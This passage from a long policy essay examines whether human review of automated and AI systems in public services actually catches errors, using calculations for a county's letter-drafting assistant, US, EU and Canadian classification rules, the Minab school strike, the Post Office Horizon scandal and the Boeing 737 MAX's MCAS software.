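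The second objection, from Green, is that a promise of human review gives the officials who approve systems a false sense of security, so they adopt systems that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. The promise also shifts the blame for errors to the reviewer, who had no say in buying the system.

Green's example of false security is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may only support decisions that judges would have made anyway. To improve sentencing, a score has to change some sentences, and then its accuracy matters.

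Green illustrates the shifting of blame with a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the police's investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective had done a poor job, but the chief had also said that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and neither the detective nor the detective's commander had decided that Detroit should use the software.

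### Replies to Green

Some of the best evidence against Green's first objection is in the same article. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The Dutch police officers and the West Point cadets also resisted advice they thought was wrong, at least much of the time. People do best when they know the work and can check the answer, so Green's "vast majority" of evidence may partly reflect how many experiments used people who didn't know the work.

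Green also accepts that better design might help. For example, having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the machine's has improved results in some experiments. A county could do this for a sample of letters, though doing it for all of them would take most of the time the assistant saves.

A defender of review could add that it can be worth having even if it is unreliable, because reviewers who catch 40 per cent of wrong letters still spare many families a mistake. Green would not abolish review, but would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of review works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the system. The disagreement is mainly about whether officials may assume that review works or must demonstrate it.

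The claim that review makes officials approve worse systems is plausible but less well supported. Green infers it from the wording of policies and from cases like *Loomis*. Testing it would require showing officials the same proposal with and without a promise of review and comparing their decisions. Caution is still warranted, because vendors and departments usually promise that a person will check without saying how many errors that person will catch.

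### What the catch rate does to the county's letters

Suppose two offices use an AI assistant to draft letters, and 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong. In the first office, caseworkers catch 90 per cent of the wrong drafts, so 0.5 per cent of all letters go out wrong (5 × 0.1). In the second, they catch 40 per cent, so 3 per cent go out wrong (5 × 0.6). Both offices can truthfully say that a person reviews every letter, but the second office's error rate is six times as high.

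Reviewers can also make a correct letter wrong. The table shows what happens to 10,000 letters, of which 500 start out wrong, if reviewers spoil none of the correct letters and if they spoil 1 per cent of them.

| Share of wrong letters caught | Wrong letters sent if reviewers spoil none | Wrong letters sent if they spoil 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | – |
| 40 per cent | 300 | 395 |
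| 90 per cent | 50 | 145 |

Reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the errors remove 200 of them. If they also spoiled 200 of the 9,500 correct letters, or about 2 per cent, the county would send as many wrong letters as it would without review. If they spoiled more than 200, review would increase the number of wrong letters.

The number of errors reviewers catch depends on how much time they have. If checking a letter properly takes five minutes and the assistant writes 200 letters a day, review takes nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs. A single reviewer working seven hours would have about two minutes per letter. An official who is told that staff will review everything can do this calculation during the meeting.

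### Why the two checks are not independent

Multiplying the assistant's error rate by the reviewers' miss rate gives the error rate in the final letters only if reviewers keep missing the same share of errors. That share depends on which errors the assistant makes, so an improvement in the assistant may not fully carry through to the letters.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 letters are wrong. Thirty have obvious faults, such as a missing name, and reviewers catch 27 of them. The other 20 contain a plausible but invented rule, and reviewers catch only two. In total, reviewers catch 29 of the 50, or 58 per cent, and 21 wrong letters go out.

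The vendor then adds a filter that removes all the obvious faults, cutting the assistant's error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. An official who assumes that reviewers will still catch 58 per cent of errors expects about eight wrong letters per 1,000 to go out. In fact 18 do, because reviewers are bad at spotting the errors that remain. The assistant makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but residents receive only 14 per cent fewer wrong letters.

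The assistant and the reviewer may also rely on the same information. If the search misses the handbook's chapter on students, a caseworker who checks the letter against the passages on the screen may find that the two match. To notice the mistake, the caseworker has to remember that the missing chapter exists. Reading the draft first makes this harder, because people tend to start from the answer in front of them and adjust it too little.

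A system's good record can also weaken review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A caseworker who has approved 60 correct letters in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. The county could measure this by adding letters with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

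Finally, officials can weaken both checks by relying on each to make up for the other. One official may accept a less accurate assistant because they believe caseworkers will catch its errors, while a colleague may give caseworkers less time because they believe the assistant is accurate. Possibly nobody has measured the assistant's accuracy or how many errors the caseworkers catch.

### The school strike in Minab

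Armed forces also say that a person makes the final decision. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces reportedly used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, extensively. According to Kahn and colleagues, it gave senior commanders information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly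 ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The deaths and Maven's use in the campaign are therefore much better established than any link between them. The public record doesn't show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how long that person had to check it. If old intelligence was the cause, it could have misled a human reviewer with or without AI.

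### Review in law and in contracts

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

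This is more demanding than many of the policies Green criticised, which included the Act's 2021 draft. It still doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because, if two reviewers each miss 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 36 per cent, but they still miss 60 per cent if the second simply trusts the first.

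Public bodies outside the EU can ask for similar things in a contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, say that buyers rarely turn principles such as human oversight into explicit requirements, and so leave the design of review to the vendor. They recommend that a tender specify:

- where a person has to confirm a decision;
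- how staff can override, suspend or switch off the system's recommendations;
- who deals with uncertain or unusual cases;
- which staff have the authority to do each of these things.

Abbasi and colleagues derived this advice from earlier research and leave testing it to future work. They did not examine a set of tenders, so their paper doesn't show how often public bodies already include such terms. But they recognise that a formal review step can be useless in practice, for example because the screen is badly designed or staff have too little time.

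Their sample clause would require the system to let a human operator override any recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. The county's assistant could meet it even if caseworkers never overrode anything. The log would at least show how often caseworkers overrode the assistant, though a low number could mean that the letters were good or that nobody was reading them.

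Abbasi and colleagues also recommend acceptance tests, in which representative users work through realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the system. The county could mix 50 letters with known errors into several hundred correct ones and give its caseworkers the same two minutes per letter they would have in normal use. This would give officials an estimate of the catch rate before they decided whether to rely on the caseworkers' review.

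## How a belief about the system becomes an approval or a ban

An official deciding whether to approve an AI system has to weigh its benefits against how often they believe it fails and how much harm a failure does. Few officials write this reasoning down. More often they answer a question on a form, and their answer determines whether anyone has to measure the failure rate.

### The sum behind an approval

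The simplest rule is to approve a system if the benefit per case is greater than the expected loss:

approve if benefit > chance of failure × loss from a failure

Suppose each letter from the county's benefits assistant saves $4 after software and review costs, and each wrong letter costs $200 in missed benefits, appeals and corrections. The county breaks even when 2 per cent of letters are wrong (4 ÷ 200 = 0.02). The official expects caseworkers to catch 90 per cent of the wrong drafts, as in the better of the two offices compared earlier, but they catch only 40 per cent.

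| | What the official believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that go out wrong | 0.5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Benefit per letter | $4 | $4 |
| Expected loss per letter | $1 | $6 |
| Net result per letter | $3 gain | $2 loss |
| Net result for 10,000 letters | $30,000 gain | $20,000 loss |

Both columns describe the same assistant, which gets 5 per cent of its drafts wrong. Reviewers would have to catch 60 per cent of the wrong drafts for the county to break even.

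An imagined danger can have the opposite effect. In a county where only 0.5 per cent of letters are actually wrong, a privacy officer might believe that the model retains whatever residents type. If the officer puts the chance of a leak at 1 per cent per letter and the damage at $500, the expected loss rises by $5 to $6 per letter. The officer then refuses the assistant, and the county gives up $3 on every letter, a loss that won't appear in its accounts.

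The rule leaves out caseworkers' errors and who bears the losses. If caseworkers already get 1 per cent of their letters wrong, only the assistant's additional errors count against it, and the break-even rate rises to 3 per cent. The county saves the $4, while families bear most of the $200. An official who counted only the $50 it might cost the county to correct a letter would accept an error rate of up to 8 per cent. That official may understand the system well but ignore the families' losses.

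The same arithmetic gives the value of a test. An official who thinks error rates of 0.5 and 3 per cent are equally likely should approve the assistant, because the average of 1.75 per cent gives an expected gain of 50 cents a letter. If the official could learn the true rate first and refuse the assistant at 3 per cent, the expected gain would rise to $1.50. Knowing the rate is therefore worth $1 a letter, or $10,000 over 10,000 letters. Checking 300 finished letters would usually be enough to tell which rate is right, because about nine would be wrong at 3 per cent and one or two at 0.5 per cent.

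### The American question

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), applies the high-impact label only to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies still used this definition in August 2026.

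Agencies apply the "high-impact" category when they list their AI uses each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes the multiple-choice question "Is the AI use case high-impact?" An agency that answers yes for a fully deployed system must fill in nine more fields on matters such as testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals, which it can skip if it answers no.

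A federal agency with an assistant like the county's could easily conclude that it is not high-impact, because the assistant only drafts and a caseworker decides. OMB even lets agencies report some common uses collectively, including "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials", as long as they are not high-impact. But if the caseworker approves nearly every draft unread, the draft is in effect the decision. Vought partly anticipated this, writing that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

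In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the federal personnel office, concludes that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact. The classification depends on how officials use the tool, a test Kupor calls "functional, not formal". A tool that screens résumés avoids the high-impact label only if an official reviews the whole application, justifies the decision from the underlying documents, and would have reached the same result without the AI's summary. If officials merely ratify the tool's output, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

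These conditions are sensible, but they concern how officials will behave once the tool is in use, and the agency has to choose the label before then. They also conflict with the reason for buying the tool. Kupor wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and an official who still reads every page of every application will save little time. The conditions are therefore less likely to hold the more useful the tool is as a shortcut.

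OMB memo M-25-21 lists uses of AI that are presumed to be high-impact. An official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision, and has to send the paperwork to OMB only if OMB asks for it. The memo requires an independent reviewer inside the agency only for uses the agency has already labelled high-impact. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons for deciding that a listed use is not high-impact, and outsiders have used these summaries to question the decisions.

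Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in their 2025 inventories, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, or about one for every four that got the label.

Departments differ widely in how often they label an AI use "high impact". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services applied the label to two of its nearly 450 uses, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs, 36 per cent at Justice and 23 per cent at Homeland Security. One use the health department ruled out is a Palantir system that pulls details from government notices about children separated from their parents. A year earlier, the department had called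 the system "safety-impacting". It now reasoned that the system was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and so was not a principal basis for any decision.

An official who thinks of extraction as copying will find that convincing. But a model can miss a sentence or fill a field with something plausible but wrong, and whoever acts on the record may never open the original notice. The department's systems may really have changed, however. In 2024 it said that a related tool, used for reports about the safety of children released from its care, recommended which reports to handle first. The 2025 entry did not mention this.

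FedScoop says it is unclear whether the department misclassified anything. Departments do different work, so different rates are not proof of error. An auditor could get better evidence by sampling uses from several departments, hiding the labels, and having people who had watched the systems in use reclassify them. The Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses, and the inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

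None of this would apply to the county, even if a federal grant paid for its assistant. Bateyko and Levy (2025) point out in *One Bad NOFO?* that M-25-21 does not cover grants. They searched 40,514 federal grant announcements from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programmes had criteria or conditions specific to AI. In one case, housing officials used grant money meant for fighting crime to buy cameras, then used facial recognition to track their tenants. The federal housing department found they had broken no rule, but it banned automated surveillance in later grants.

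### The European and Canadian questions

The European Union's AI Act lists the assessment of eligibility for public benefits among its high-risk uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person will make, but a system that profiles individuals never qualifies.

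This exemption rests on much the same belief as in the United States, that software which prepares a file does not influence the decision. Yet a summary prepared for the file may decide the case if it leaves out a resident's disability. In Europe, however, the provider assesses whether its system qualifies for the exemption, so a public body may never consider the question. The provider must document its reasons, and national authorities can demand them, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

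The obligations for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and no longer requiring providers to register exempted systems in a public database. Without registration, researchers could not compare exemptions as journalists have compared the American labels. The exemption is also too new to have a comparable record.

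Under a Treasury Board directive in force since 2019, Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose answers are scored to give one of four impact levels. One question is "Which of the following best describes the type of automation you are planning?" A department that chooses partial automation, in which the system supports an officer, gets a lower score than one that chooses full automation. A department therefore understates the impact if it believes its officers will exercise judgement but in practice they accept what the system recommends.

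A department can also take 15 per cent off its impact score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for precautions such as consultation and data checks. This deduction lowers a score of 52 per cent to about 44 per cent, which moves the system from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where the system may decide alone. The precautions may be worth having, but a department can earn the points without showing that it made fewer wrong decisions as a result.

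Departments complete the assessment themselves and must publish it. Systems at level II and above also need a review by qualified experts. There is little public evidence on how often departments misclassify systems. Canada's first register of federal AI systems, released in November 2025, had about 400 entries, while departments had published only a few dozen assessments. Many of the registered systems make no decisions about individuals and don't need an assessment, so the gap is a reason to check the others but doesn't prove that departments misclassified them.

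### What counts as AI

Somebody has to recognise a system as AI before any of these questions comes up. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers in 2019 and compared their definitions of AI with those in published policy documents. Researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policy documents tended to compare machines with human thought and behaviour. Comparisons with humans suit imagined future machines better than software already in use. Earlier research cited in the paper found that city employees did not regard automated licence plate readers or software that compares booking photos as AI. An official who thinks of AI as humanlike could read a rule about AI carefully and still not apply it to a licence plate reader on a police car.

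Current definitions are more technical. Vought's memo M-25-21 lists techniques such as machine learning and states that no system is too simple to count, but it excludes software whose behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote. The EU's definition has a similar exclusion. The county's benefits calculator would fall outside both definitions, although a wrong rule in it could end benefits for thousands of families. Canada's directive also covers rule-based systems, because its definition depends on whether the technology assists or replaces an official's judgement.

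People also mistake other systems for AI. GAO, the federal audit office, examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

### The memo on "unbiased" models

In December 2025, OMB added a requirement for large language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) requires agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The requirement applies to new purchases and, where practicable, to existing contracts. It will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

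An agency must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. It may ask for more, such as the system instructions, the filters, bias test results, and any changes that a reseller made to the developer's model.

The memo describes models in two different ways. Its principles treat truthfulness and neutrality as traits that a model has or lacks, and bias as something a developer might "intentionally encode". In its appendix, the output also depends on instructions, filters, fine-tuning and any companies between the developer and the agency. The appendix is closer to how a deployed system works, but most of the information about those layers is optional, so an agency can meet the minimum with a general document about the model and learn nothing about how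 its own system is configured.

One suggested bias test gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics. A model could treat both parties fairly and still give a resident last year's income limit for benefits. An official who sees that a product complies with the "truth-seeking" principle might reasonably but wrongly assume that somebody had checked its answers on benefits.

Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors evaluate themselves, the summary documents have no required level of detail, and most major developers already had contracts. These criticisms are good, but her description of the technology is less reliable. She writes that language models simply reflect patterns in their training data and have no means of determining what is factual. Products that retrieve and cite documents let users check the facts, and Anthropic's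 researchers found that Claude declined some questions by default when it did not recognise a name. A buyer who accepted Hickok's description would have no reason to compare two products' error rates, which can differ greatly.

*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration's new purchasing clause on AI was due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested.

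### Other reasons for a bad approval

An official who understands a bad system well may still approve it because the budget is tight, a deadline is close, a superior wants it, or the official cares most about avoiding blame. Each of these reasons should leave different evidence than a mistaken belief would.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The official's written estimate of the failure rate is wrong, and correcting it changes the decision |
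| Budget | The decision changes with the price, but not with the failure rate |
| Deadline | Labels change shortly before a due date, although the systems and their uses do not |
| Political pressure | Decisions change when leaders or their instructions change, without new evidence |
| Blame avoidance | The official wants signatures and precedents more than measurements |

A low price can tempt officials to approve a system. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply its Grok model to the federal government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI's contract cost $1. Under the decision rule, a free product is worth more, but perhaps not much more. If the county's software costs $1 per letter and the vendor gives it away, the benefit rises from $4 to $5 and the break-even error rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The county would still lose money at an error rate of 3 per cent. An official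 who knew that rate and approved the assistant because it was free would have misjudged the costs rather than the AI.

Deadlines may explain some of the changes in federal labels. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that in their April inventories the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy had done the same with two Microsoft Copilot products, which exempted those products from the requirements. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted officials to review the labels, but it doesn't show why they changed them. They may have corrected labels that were too strict, since an office assistant like Copilot often isn't the basis for decisions about people. Veterans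 Affairs, by contrast, filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment.

The rules themselves include political pressure to adopt AI. In M-25-21, Vought tells agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI and to remove bureaucratic requirements, and Kupor's memo opens by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by not using AI. An official under this pressure may choose the label with fewer requirements without holding any particular belief about the tool. Political pressure can also discourage use, as it did when the White House ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

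Officials who fear blame can look like officials who misunderstand the rules. According to FedScoop, Adam Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Those agencies may have misread the rule, or they may have understood it and feared criticism. Starr's post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, offers agencies a "documented, defensible route to AI", which is what officials who feared criticism would want. OPM wants agencies to use more AI, and it gave no figures for useful tools that agencies had turned down. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but worries more about the opposite error, in which influential tools escape the safeguards.

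These explanations can also combine. An official who needs an approval by Friday has a reason to believe that the caseworkers will catch the errors, and to avoid asking how many they catch. One way to find out whether such a belief affects the decision is to correct it beforehand. If the county's official learns that reviewers catch 40 per cent of wrong drafts and then refuses the assistant or pays for better review, the belief mattered. If the official approves it anyway and gives a new reason, the decision probably rested on something else. The government's case against Anthropic changed in a similar way.

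Officials' current paperwork rarely has enough detail to show why they misread a rule. Anex-Ries complained that the health department's justifications were only two sentences long, too short to distinguish an honest misreading from what he called an "opportunistic" one. An agency could show the difference by having officials write down, before they choose a label, what share of outputs they expect to be wrong, how they know, and what error rate would change their choice.

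## Two cases in which technical assurances failed: Post Office Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX

Programmers wrote the rules of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system and the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software by hand, so neither was AI. But people who could not inspect these systems relied on technical assurances, meaning statements about how a system works that are offered as reasons not to worry about it. Courts and inquiries later published the emails, test results and testimony, so we know much more about who believed what, and when, than we do for most approvals of AI.

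### Two assurances about Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999, and Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record their transactions. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the 11 years before. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024.

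The jump in convictions could have been a sign of faulty software, but it could also have meant that a better accounting system was catching more thieves. The Post Office told doubters that Horizon was "robust" and that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. If the software made no mistakes and nobody else could change the figures, the subpostmaster must have lost or taken the missing money.

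The High Court examined both assurances in a case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. The questions included whether bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts and whether anyone had remote access, according to a summary in the records of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor was somewhat better but still had a significant number of bugs. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data without the subpostmaster knowing. In the first version, they could insert a transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's own.

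The judgment and witness evidence to the later public inquiry show how long the assurances continued after somebody had reason to doubt them.

| Date | The assurance | What somebody already knew |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | The Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for his shortfall | Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu engineer who testified in the case, had written in 2006 that one bug "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks" |
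| August 2010 | Rod Ismay, a Post Office finance manager, told senior colleagues that Horizon was robust and had no "backdoors" | Fujitsu's support staff could insert transactions into branch accounts |
| October 2010 | The Post Office relied on Horizon to prosecute Seema Misra, and Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu testified about the system | Jenkins had written a note about a bug that affected about 60 branches, and the Post Office's lawyers received it days before the trial |
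| December 2010 | Ed Davey, the responsible minister, passed on the Post Office's denial that anyone could manipulate accounts remotely | Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed changing branches' figures to correct that bug |
| July 2013 | Jo Swinson, a later minister, told Parliament that outside investigators had found no systemic problems | The same investigators had reported that defects affected 76 branches |
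| 2015 | The Post Office stated publicly that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit recorded transactions | The accountancy firm Deloitte had reported in 2014 that transactions could be added to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's approval |

### Why the evidence did not travel

Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults for one another in support tickets and an error log. Subpostmasters could not see these records, and many remember helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Each subpostmaster therefore knew only of their own unexplained shortfall, while Fujitsu had the information that could have revealed a pattern. Even in the 2019 case, the Post Office at first resisted handing over the error log.

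People at the Post Office also had reasons to keep bad news to themselves. According to notes of a 2010 meeting about the newly discovered bug, publicity could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" and affect court cases. In his August report, Ismay argued against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review to the courts and might have to halt its prosecutions. He later told the inquiry that his managers had asked him only for reasons to be confident in Horizon. An executive who received the report could easily have mistaken it for a balanced assessment.

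Executives sometimes asked for reassurance in a way that made it harder to answer honestly. In January 2015 Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, was preparing to appear before a committee of MPs. She emailed colleagues to ask whether remote access was possible, and added, "I need to say no it is not possible". Vennells told the inquiry that she had wanted the facts, but an employee reading the email could tell which answer she hoped to hear.

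The wording of the assurances also helped them go unchallenged. "No systemic problems" could be an accurate report of what the investigators had found so far, but someone who read only that phrase would not learn about the 76 branches, just as the county's board would not learn about wrong letters from the heading "no major concerns". Similarly, denying that anyone could "edit" a transaction doesn't rule out that someone could add one. Adding a transaction also changes the balance, but few ministers would think to ask about the difference.

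It is still unclear how far each person believed what they were saying. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. RTÉ quotes his conclusion that a number of senior and junior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The remaining five volumes will cover the history in detail. Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that they were still some months from completion and that he had begun sending warning letters to people he intends to criticise. Those people may persuade him to change or drop his criticisms.

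### What "robust" could not settle

Even if Horizon had been robust, that would not have shown who was responsible for a particular shortfall. Suppose, with invented figures, that 11,000 branches produce 12 sets of accounts each a year, for a total of 132,000. A bug creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000, and theft creates a real one equally often. Bugs then cause no shortfall in 99.99 per cent of accounts. But each year there are still about 13 false shortfalls and 13 thefts, so an investigator who always blames the subpostmaster will be wrong half the time.

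The calculation is the same as for the county's fraud detector, where most alerts were wrong even though the program was "95 per cent accurate". A court needs to know what share of shortfalls come from bugs. The Post Office could have estimated this only by investigating a sample of shortfalls without assuming that the subpostmaster was at fault.

The claim that Horizon was "robust" was also hard to disprove because the Post Office did not attach a number to it. If the Post Office had promised that bugs would affect no more than five branches a year, the 2010 bug would have broken that promise. Without such a limit, a manager could learn of a bug at 60 branches and still call the system robust, since thousands of other branches were unaffected.

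### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law also favoured the Post Office. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts assume a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. This presumption comes from common law rather than an act of Parliament.

The law on computer evidence was once stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on such evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output, as Baroness Chakrabarti explains in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according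 to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it in 1999, as Horizon was arriving in branches.

The Law Commission reasoned that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or came from the data that people entered, so proof that the machine was working would add little. It also thought that such proof was becoming harder to provide as systems grew more complex. Its view of errors doesn't fit a network in which a fault can silently duplicate or lose a transaction and leave a plausible total, though it may fit simpler failures, such as a broken display on a pocket calculator.

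The presumption can be rebutted. The EWI, a body for expert witnesses, explains that if a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. In practice, a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records to show this, but had little hope of getting them without first raising doubt about the software. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more disclosure before her trial, without success, and she was pregnant when she went to prison.

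But the presumption was probably not the only cause of the convictions. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. Prosecutors also had a duty to disclose known bugs that might help the defence, regardless of the presumption. Section 69 might not have helped much if companies had met it with a standard form. In the 2019 case, a Fujitsu employee's witness statement still contained stock wording, very close to section 69, that the system had been operating properly at all material times.

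Critics have been trying to change the law on computer evidence for years. In April 2024 the previous government objected that almost all criminal cases rely on such evidence to some extent, so a change could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replies in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* that if computer evidence is so common, it can't be allowed to "remain above the law". Both arguments have merit. A shoplifting trial may depend on a till receipt and a timestamp, and if prosecutors had to call an engineer for each, they would bring far fewer cases.

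Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible reforms. The EWI reports that the ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device only records. This would exclude most text messages and camera footage. Horizon would be harder to classify because it recorded the sales that subpostmasters typed in but also calculated the shortfalls.

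In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment after a minister indicated there might be another way forward. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported the same month that another minister, Lord Stockwood, had promised to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". By the next debate, in March, the government had turned to changing the rules of court procedure instead of the presumption. Kidron thanked the minister but called this a "quick fix", according to Parallel Parliament, and asked how a defendant could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system.

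The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The drafts are meant to improve parties' compliance with existing law on business records and on machine output that depends on what a person entered. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The presumption therefore survives, and the drafts would help most where a party overlooks existing requirements.

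### How MCAS changed

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces how Boeing expanded the system during development.

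| | As Boeing first described it | As it flew |
|---|---|---|
| When it acted | In unusual high-speed manoeuvres | At low speeds too |
| What set it off | A steep angle to the oncoming air, together with high g-force | A steep angle alone |
| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing made the change in early 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Slower air exerts less force on the stabiliser, so MCAS had to move it further to have the same effect. The stabiliser could move a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, and a single activation could now use up to about half of that range instead of about an eighth.

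Removing the g-force condition mattered as much as the larger movement. In the original design, a faulty angle sensor could not set off MCAS by itself in ordinary flight, because the g-force was too low. In the final design, a faulty sensor could set it off alone, and MCAS read only one sensor at a time. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS paused for a few seconds and could then push the nose down again.

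That is roughly what happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had responded to a single malfunctioning sensor that wrongly indicated a stall. The two crashes killed 346 people.

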